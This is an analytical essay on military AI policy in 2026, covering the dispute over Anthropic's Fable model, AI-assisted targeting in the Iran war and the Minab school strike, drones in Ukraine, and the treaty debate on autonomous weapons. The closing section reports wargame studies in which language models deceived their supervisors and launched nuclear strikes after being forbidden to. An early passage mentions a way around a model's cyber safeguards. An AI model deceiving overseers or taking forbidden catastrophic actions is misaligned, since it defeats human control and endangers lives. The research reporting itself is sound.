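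David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

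About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI had meanwhile confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's framework for reviewing frontier models is now voluntary "in name only".

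The Anthropic episode is good evidence that US officials see a commercial model as a security asset that they may need to keep from foreigners. It is weaker evidence of a plan to stay ahead of China, because the order treated British and Chinese users alike and the dispute was over cyber safeguards. Hostility towards the company may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Stratfor warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their own models.

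### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, describes the software behind this pace. The central system was Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven as an additional "reasoning layer".

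Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had shortened some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations credited AI with getting threat warnings to pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The same software can protect a country's own aircrews as well as help attack the enemy.

These figures come from commanders with an interest in the program's success, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same air force would have struck without Maven. The United States also had overwhelming firepower. But the reported cut from 20 minutes to a few seconds is so large that at least some of it seems very likely to be real.

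Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven may have improved a good deal by 2026, but people still need to check the results of a fast system with a modest success rate, which takes up some of the time the software saves.

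The speed did not bring a lasting victory either. Cooper said the campaign had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. In July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven helped American forces find and strike targets quickly, but it could not identify which strikes, if any, would make Iran give in.

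### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

American intelligence believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The site had changed, but analysts had not adequately updated its record, according to *Explained| How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The military also missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The targeting platform had displayed these warnings,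 according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon's unreleased review reportedly blames old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system (International Business Times UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026).

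These accounts are largely compatible. Maven may have recommended the school because its data described the site as a naval base, and an officer may then have approved the strike without checking. A human planner using the same record could have made the same mistake. AI probably changed how many targets officers had to review and how long they had for each. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

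The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reported that US Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts favour automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which might have flagged the school. So the military treated a failure of AI-assisted targeting partly as a reason to adopt more AI.

### Drones in Ukraine

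The war in Ukraine is a better test of AI on cheap weapons, because both sides have used drones in huge numbers and have had years to respond to each other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that Russia and Ukraine both rapidly increased their production and use of drones while international talks on weapons continued.

AI has helped most with the last part of a drone's flight. An operator picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone keeps following it if jamming breaks the radio link. In the CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar (2025) estimated that this guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine. A gain of that size matters even if the software is simple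 and a person still chooses every target.

Finding a target in the first place is harder for the software, because even an expensive recognition system can miss one hidden under a cheap net and some branches. A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Russia also found a way around jamming that does not depend on AI. It fitted drones with a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. Ukraine soon did the same. By the end of 2025, neither country had achieved a decisive breakthrough with its drones.

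Ukraine has no frontier AI company, yet its engineers have used cheap processors to give small drones useful autonomy. A lead in the largest models does not automatically give a country an advantage in this kind of weapon.

### The gap between the United States and China

The United States has far more computing power than China. In its January strategy, the Department of War lists AI computing among America's "core asymmetric advantages" and plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in the country's AI sector. The chip controls help preserve this lead by limiting what Chinese companies can buy.

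The gap in models is much smaller. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, and Chinese companies often publish the weights, so other governments can run these models on their own computers.

China can stay this close with much less compute partly because following is easier than leading. A company that follows already knows that a given ability is possible, can read published research, and may be able to distil a rival's model.

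Compute also matters after training. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger, because it can search for more software flaws or analyse more intercepted messages. Comparing only the models may therefore understate the American advantage in practice.

### Whether a lead would last

The case for a lasting lead depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and research goes twice as fast once models reach a certain level. In the six months before the Chinese laboratory reaches that level, the American one does as much research as would previously have taken a year. The gap in ability doubles, although the Chinese laboratory is still only six months behind in time.

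The delay would grow only if the leader had something that the follower could not get, such as much more compute. This is why chip controls matter so much to people who expect AI to accelerate its own development. If they are right, a moderate advantage in chips could become a very large one in cyber operations or weapons design. A large gap might also be decisive even if it lasted only a few months, if the leader could turn it into usable military power in that time.

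That last condition is hard to meet because armed forces adopt technology slowly. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department has historically made too little use of AI. The records behind the Minab strike are another example, because the Defense Intelligence Agency was late in moving from an old target database to its replacement. A better model would not have corrected the entry by itself. Wortzel finds that China's People's Liberation Army is struggling to balance political control with technological progress. A laboratory can release a new model in a day, but officers have to learn to use it, connect it to old systems and find out when it fails.

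Technology also spreads while armed forces are adopting it, sometimes because the leading country shares it. According to Brennan, American forces reportedly used a tool similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia select targets in Yemen, and set up a military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. Israel had been using AI to recommend targets for years before the Iran war. In the June dispute, even Anthropic argued that the disputed abilities of its newest model were already widely available from competitors.

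The evidence is uneven across the six routes. Faster targeting and cheap drones have both worked in combat, although neither has yet won a war by itself. The threat warnings in Iran provide some battlefield evidence for AI intelligence analysis, but agencies keep most of their results secret. The public evidence on cyber operations comes mainly from tests of models rather than from wars between major powers. The effects on economic growth and AI research are still mostly forecasts, at least on the scale that would shift the balance of power.

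Rivals have fairly quickly copied or countered the AI advantages proven in war. A decisive and lasting lead would most likely have to come from AI that speeds up its own development, and no country has yet gained such a lead this way. But governments cannot rule out that one will, and a government that waits for proof could find that a rival already has the lead.

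## The case against binding multilateral rules

Governments that hope to gain an advantage over rivals have a strong reason to avoid limits, but they seldom give that reason at the UN. The United States, Russia, Israel and India make arguments there that a state not seeking an advantage could also accept, such as that existing law is adequate or that automated weapons could spare civilians. These arguments vary in strength, regardless of the diplomats' motives.

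The four governments also emphasise different arguments. Russia argues mainly on legal grounds. At the November conference, according to Jurist, it said that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, and cited its own 2024 working paper on balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States objects most to international control and presents its own military policy as a better model. Israel, which often comes under rocket and missile attack, stresses the military and humanitarian benefits of automation. India has argued in the CCW since the mid-2010s that new controls must not widen the technology gap between states. It has long complained that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 favours the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, and a treaty that suited today's leaders in military AI could leave India behind again.

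### Whether existing law is enough

Humanitarian law already applies to every new weapon, and national reviews should stop any weapon that cannot comply. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat existing duties or add ones that nobody has shown to be necessary.

Most governments at the November conference replied that the states that drafted the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Two officers could launch the same radar-hunting munition, one letting it search five square kilometres for 20 minutes and the other 500 square kilometres for ten hours. Humanitarian law requires both to take every feasible precaution, but it sets no maximum area or time and does not settle whether a person must see the target before the strike. The policies of individual allies do not settle these questions either. Britain requires "human oversight", but an officer could arguably exercise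 it without judging each strike.

Defenders of the existing law can answer that much of it is open-ended. No rule specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive", yet armies apply the proportionality test every day. Defenders can add that a treaty requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase many campaigners favour, would leave the same question open. This is a fair objection to a vague treaty, but a weaker one to a treaty with specific limits on areas, durations or types of target.

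The argument is weaker where it relies on weapons reviews. Each government reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results, so other states usually cannot check them. Of these four governments, only Russia has a treaty duty to conduct the reviews, under Additional Protocol I.

### Defining a technology that keeps changing

A treaty has to define what it limits, and opponents fear that the definition would soon be out of date. According to Just Security, people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and the term "agentic warfare" has now added to the confusion. A treaty written in 2016 with humanoid robots in mind might have missed the software that now guides a cheap drone to its target after jamming cuts the radio link. Correcting that mistake in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would require every party's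 agreement. Russia argued in 2017 that states should not restrict in advance a class of weapons with hardly any working examples.

That last reason has weakened as armies have sent more autonomous weapons into combat. The broader worry has some merit, but diplomats can largely avoid the problem by defining a weapon by what it does rather than how it works. The Pentagon has used almost the same definition since 2012, even though the underlying software changed completely over the following decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

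A weapon that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes is harder to classify. The Pentagon treats such a weapon as autonomous when deciding whether senior officials must approve it. A treaty could do the same, although other states would still have difficulty finding out which modes a weapon has.

### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

The humanitarian argument is the most ambitious of the six because it implies that strict limits on AI could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States made this argument to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) says that AI will reduce unintentional harm by improving commanders' "situational awareness", their knowledge of who and what is around them. In his June memorandum, Trump likewise promises "precise operations that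 minimize harm to civilians".

The United States argued in a 2018 working paper that autonomy in weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A munition that found no target could disarm or destroy itself, so that a child would not later find it live in a field. Software could warn a commander about civilians near a target. A robot could hold its fire in a confusing situation where a frightened soldier might shoot, because no one would die if the enemy destroyed it. Israel has similarly argued that autonomous weapons might help armies comply with the law.

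Human control does not guarantee restraint. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had repeatedly attacked civilians they could see on camera in Ukraine's Kherson region. A drone that detected civilians and aborted the strike would have harmed fewer of them. But a government that wanted to kill civilians would not install that feature, so the technology helps mainly when the attacker already intends to follow the law.

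A precise weapon helps only if it is aimed at the right target. In Minab, American intelligence wrongly listed a school as part of a naval base, and a more accurate missile would not have saved the children inside. Better information might have, which is why the American argument about situational awareness is plausible. However, that argument supports good decision-support software much more than it supports weapons that choose their own targets.

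The number of strikes also matters. Suppose 2 per cent of an air force's strikes kill civilians by mistake, and AI halves that rate. If AI also lets the air force go from 1,000 strikes a month to 3,000, its mistakes rise from 20 to 30, and more civilians die even though each strike is safer. Faster targeting might still save lives by shortening a war, though the war against Iran is not an encouraging example.

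The claim that autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than human-operated ones is a reasonable hypothesis, but no good public comparison of the two in similar battles exists. If the claim is right about some autonomous weapons, those weapons should be legal, but that would not justify leaving unpredictable ones unregulated.

### Attacks too fast for people to answer

When many missiles arrive at once, requiring a person to approve every defensive shot would lead to the deaths of people the weapon is there to protect. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 27 kilometres in 30 seconds. If a warship's radar first detects missiles at that distance, and an officer needs ten seconds to assess and approve each interception, the crew can respond to about three. If ten arrive together, the ship will probably sink. Israel faces a similar problem when many rockets approach its cities at once.

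This argument is convincing for missile defence. But few supporters of a treaty want to ban such systems, which fire at objects rather than people, in a small area and under an operator's supervision. The American directive has an exception for roughly these uses, and treaty drafters could borrow it.

The argument is harder to answer when military planners extend it to attack. If an enemy's drones choose targets in seconds, an army that waits for human approval may lose the battle. But if that army speeds up its own drones, the enemy has the same reason to automate further. This is the security dilemma again, and it means that speed gives both sides as much reason to want a limit as it gives one side to refuse it.

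### Rules that only some would keep

The American delegation also complained in October 2025 of "persistent non-compliance by certain states" with arms-control agreements. That complaint did not concern AI, but the White House made a similar one about rivals' military AI in June 2026.

Suppose two rivals agree that a person must approve every target. One builds its forces around the rule, with enough operators and secure radio links for approval to work even when communications are jammed. The other trains with the rule in peacetime, then removes the approval step with a software update when war begins. The side that kept the rule has paid for the operators and links, and it fights more slowly. It is hard to know whether inspectors could detect preparations for such an update.

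The fear of cheating applies to humanitarian law too, but the United States does not treat other states' violations as a reason to stop obeying that law. It also requires its forces to test autonomous weapons and keep them under human judgement, whatever Russia and China do. These rules benefit the army that follows them, because an unreliable weapon can kill its own soldiers. The fear of cheating is therefore a much better argument against giving up a useful weapon than against promising to test it properly.

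### The American rejection of global AI governance

The United States objects more broadly, to global governance of civilian AI as well as weapons. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, but in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global AI governance at the Security Council. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted the change of tone. A month later the American delegation told the disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive", and that governance must respect national sovereignty.

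Kratsios repeated the position at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris a year earlier to shift the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

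On 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI, which he calls "super intelligence", was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on his next sentence. White House pool reports, and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which follows them, quote him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* quote the word "globalist" instead. The difference matters because "robust" would cover strict American laws too. "Globalist" fits better with what his officials had said for more than a year. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects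 global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his speech with Xi Jinping's call to keep the technology under human control.

American officials oppose binding international rules partly because they expect them to slow innovation and doubt that the gravest risks are real. The CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation". Officials also worry about who would write the rules. CSIS notes that Trump's AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In Washington's view, a universal body would give China and Russia influence over a technology in which the United States leads, while Chinese and Russian military programmes stayed secret.

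This would be a serious objection to an international agency that could license models or inspect American laboratories. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would be much more modest. The CCW has no such agency, and the United States could veto the text or decline to join. China and Russia could influence the wording but could not impose it on the United States.

Even voluntary texts can shape what allies expect of American forces and what AI companies are willing to sell, which may be why Washington now votes against them too. But a government that stays away from such discussions gives its rivals more influence over them.

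### What the American directive requires

In its October 2025 statement, the United States claims to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". Its best evidence is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The latest published version (2023) is much more specific than its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" suggests.

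If an officer can send the radar-hunting munition only against one particular battery, it needs no special approval. If it can also look for any radar of a certain model, it counts as autonomous and needs approval from three senior officials at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. The third official is the head of research at the first review and the head of acquisition at the second.

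Before development, reviewers check that the design would keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the munition cannot do so, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Before fielding, they check whether it has worked in realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and whether trained operators can understand its controls. Lawyers review it at both stages. If engineers later substantially change its algorithms, targets or mission, the process starts again.

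The directive also leaves a good deal of room for exceptions:

- Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior reviews, as long as they fire at objects rather than people.
- Supervised systems that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles are exempt on the same condition.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need".
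- Cyber capabilities, mines and systems that are not weapons fall outside the policy altogether, which appears to leave out most decision-support software.

Nor does the Pentagon demand the lowest possible risk. Officials have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

The directive nevertheless contains several of the safeguards that disappeared from the Geneva report in September. It requires weapons to "function as anticipated" and to use technology that the relevant staff can explain and audit. It also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles, including that AI should be "traceable" and "reliable". The United States and Russia reportedly removed very similar language from the Geneva report, even though the report would not have been binding.

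The overlap makes it hard to believe that Washington considers these standards unworkable. More likely, it accepts them as instructions to its own forces but does not want other governments to hold it to them. However, Russia may have insisted on some of these deletions, and American lawyers may have worried that the wording would come to count as a statement of existing law.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach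 the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The guidelines are also separate from the directive and less strict. Still, the review is a reason to be cautious about relying on national safeguards. Other countries know its findings only because the United States publishes its audits, and there is no comparable public audit of Russian or Chinese military AI.

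### A policy under revision

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify whether the two senior reviews are among those barriers. Liang reports that the Pentagon had already decided in January that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Since the law does not settle how much human judgement an attack needs, the directive determines much of what American forces may do with such models.

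A week after Trump's order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to the deaths of American soldiers and of civilians in allied countries. He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing local people so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego sees safeguards as protecting American power, which reverses the usual argument.

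The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No new directive was public by early December, and the 2023 version remained the latest known text, although the Pentagon could have finished a revision without releasing it. Meanwhile, it has pressed ahead with the weapons. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

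A national policy such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has advantages over a treaty. The Pentagon can correct it within months, fill it with technical detail and enforce it through the chain of command. A vague treaty might change fewer weapons than the directive has. But the directive does not restrain Russian or Chinese weapons, and the United States can weaken it at any time.

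A state can leave a CCW protocol too, but only by giving a year's notice. If it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

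## The case for binding multilateral rules

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the CCW's parties negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, with a draft due by the end of 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal did not list any weapons to ban, and negotiators would have started from the elements that the expert group agreed in September. The seven governments were therefore asking others to accept a legal form and a deadline before anyone had settled the rules.

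Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Most governments at the November conference preferred that timetable, and only about a dozen backed the one-year version. Many more countries support a treaty of some kind, and Løvold puts the number at 130.

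Stop Killer Robots (2026) also points governments to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of parties agree, he must convene a conference. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would have been enough for a majority, but the conference would probably still decide by consensus.

### A treaty in two tiers

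Most supporters want a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict. Other autonomous weapons, such as a warship's missile defences, would stay legal, with limits on where, when and against what targets militaries could use them.

The appeal that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made in August with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stops short of a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Guterres sometimes sounds as if he wants to go further. CUAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that he has called machines that kill without human control "morally repugnant".

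The ICRC has made the most detailed case for binding rules. It published short recommendations in 2021 and suggested treaty wording in its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. Its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons explains the legal reasoning.

### The Red Cross recommendations, applied to one drone

Suppose the army in the valley with two villages now wants to stop enemy infantry from reaching a bridge. An officer launches a loitering drone over the road. The drone's target profile describes one model of armoured troop carrier by shape, speed and engine heat, and the drone attacks the first vehicle that matches.

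The drone is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. An operator's input counts as human intervention only if it materially affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, so an army could not escape the treaty by adding a button that the operator always presses with no real influence on the result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what will trigger them, or cannot predict and limit their effects. The ban would cover development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. A drone might be allowed if engineers had tested its target profile at night, in rain and against decoys, and the officer using it knew which civilian vehicles could trigger an attack. It would be banned if its software kept learning after launch and changed what it attacked.

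Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, told Defense One (2021) that he expected a dispute over what "unpredictable" means. The ICRC has not settled the question. It worries mainly about software that changes during an attack, but its 2026 paper also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. Most modern image recognition uses machine learning, even when engineers freeze the software before launch. The clause would ban nearly every drone that recognises vehicles by camera if read broadly, but very few existing weapons if read narrowly.

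The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. This ban would not cover a drone programmed to target personnel carriers, although its strike may kill ten soldiers inside one. The same drone would be illegal if an officer loaded a profile of a walking soldier.

The ICRC distinguishes between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target objects because a person's legal status can change faster. An armoured carrier will almost certainly still be a military objective an hour after the weapon is launched, whereas a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. There is also no single agreed sign of surrender, and while some governments treat a white flag as surrender, others treat it as a request to talk. A swarm of drones that could not recognise surrender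 might leave no survivors, which could violate the old rule against denying quarter.

The drone would then have to satisfy several restrictions.

| Restriction | What it means for the drone |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | It may attack armoured carriers, but not civilian trucks that soldiers have borrowed |
| Limits on time and area | The officer must confine it to a certain stretch of road for a certain period |
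| Limits on the number of attacks | A drone that destroys itself attacks once, but a swarm would need a cap |
| Limits on the situation | It may not operate where civilians are present |
| Human supervision, as far as feasible | An operator must be able to watch it and call off the attack in time |
| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | If nobody can intervene, it must be able to destroy or disable itself, with a back-up such as a battery that runs out |

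The restriction to targets that are military by nature protects civilians most directly. The ICRC points out that a drone looking for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks carrying families away from the fighting. But an enemy that knew the rule could move its infantry in vans. An army following the rule would then have to use weapons that a person aims, which may be impossible under heavy jamming.

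The ICRC gives no figures for time, area or number of attacks. Negotiators would have to agree on figures or leave commanders to decide what is short and small enough. If commanders decided, the treaty would be nearly as open-ended as existing law.

The rule about civilians is the most demanding, and the ICRC has worded it in different ways. In 2024 it asked armies to avoid "concentrations" of civilians, so the drone could watch an open stretch of road between the villages. The 2026 paper would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The army would have to keep the drone out of the valley until the villagers had left, and perhaps afterward too, because their houses are civilian objects. Few populated countries could defend themselves with autonomous weapons under that rule.

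The ICRC's recommendations on supervision allow for a jammed radio link if the drone can shut itself down, a less demanding standard than critics often suppose.

According to the ICRC, armies already observe many of these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty before practice changes. Practice may already be changing, since Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons.

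### Who answers for an unlawful death

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills 30 villagers. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove that the accused meant to attack civilians or knew that the attack would hit them. The officer who deployed it meant to hit a troop carrier, the programmer did not know where it would be used, and the manufacturer met the army's specification. Campaigners call this an accountability gap, because a court may find that the deaths were unlawful but that nobody committed a crime.

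The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to hold the officer responsible for strikes by autonomous weapons. It argues that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, much as the landmine rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Governments disagree about when an attack begins, so a treaty that settled the point would make prosecution easier.

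The best objection is that ordinary weapons leave the same accountability gap. Armies seldom prosecute anyone for a mistaken strike, and a human probably approved the target in Minab. The state also remains responsible under international law for what its forces do, whichever weapon they use.

This weakens the claim that autonomous weapons create a wholly new problem, but specific rules would still help. A prosecutor would find it much easier to show that an officer let a drone search for ten hours when a treaty allowed only one hour than to show that he took too few precautions. For this to work, negotiators must agree on numerical limits, which the ICRC has so far left to them.

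### Whether a machine may choose whom to kill

In an August appeal published by the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Their objection would remain even if the machines never made a mistake. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC argues that when a machine process kills someone without any human having considered that particular person and decided that he must be killed, it undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the victim.

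Supporters also find a legal basis for this view in the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Governments disagree about how much the clause can forbid by itself, which is one reason the ICRC wants an explicit ban.

But soldiers already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not know who is in it. Death from a shell does not seem more dignified than death from a drone, and if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, banning them would sacrifice lives for a principle. The ICRC's own proposed rules are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because they would let a machine target a vehicle full of soldiers.

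A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the artillery officer at least decided to attack those people, in that place, at that time. Whether this difference matters enough to justify a ban is a moral question that accident statistics cannot settle. The argument is much stronger for banning weapons that target people than for limiting weapons that target radars or tanks.

### Escalation at machine speed

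Suppose two rival states fly autonomous drones over a disputed border, and each drone returns fire automatically. A faulty sensor reading makes one drone shoot. Dozens may be firing within a minute, before either commander knows what started it. Each government then has to persuade the other that it was an accident, without being able to explain why its drones fired or promise that it won't happen again.

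Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983, is the usual example of a person preventing such a disaster. His early-warning system reported five American missiles, but he decided it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether military AI would allow that kind of disobedience.

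People don't always slow decisions to use force. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Machines can also make restraint easier. When Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

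### What wargames and simulations have found

In 2020, a team at the RAND Corporation led by Yuna Huh Wong published the results of a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players represented the United States, China and other countries in the region, whose forces included many autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they allowed their systems to signal resolve, which could make an accident more likely. But this was one game, and nobody played the same crisis without autonomous systems for comparison.

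In a later experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the players' decisions. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a simulation with no human players, in which copies of one language model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from messages and trade deals to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, under peaceful and hostile starting conditions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models escalated at first, sometimes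 suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks.

Those models are now several generations old. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. Across 14,400 simulations, some models took catastrophic actions or deceived their supervisors without any instruction to do so. Some launched a nuclear strike after a supervisor had forbidden it, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three even newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them.

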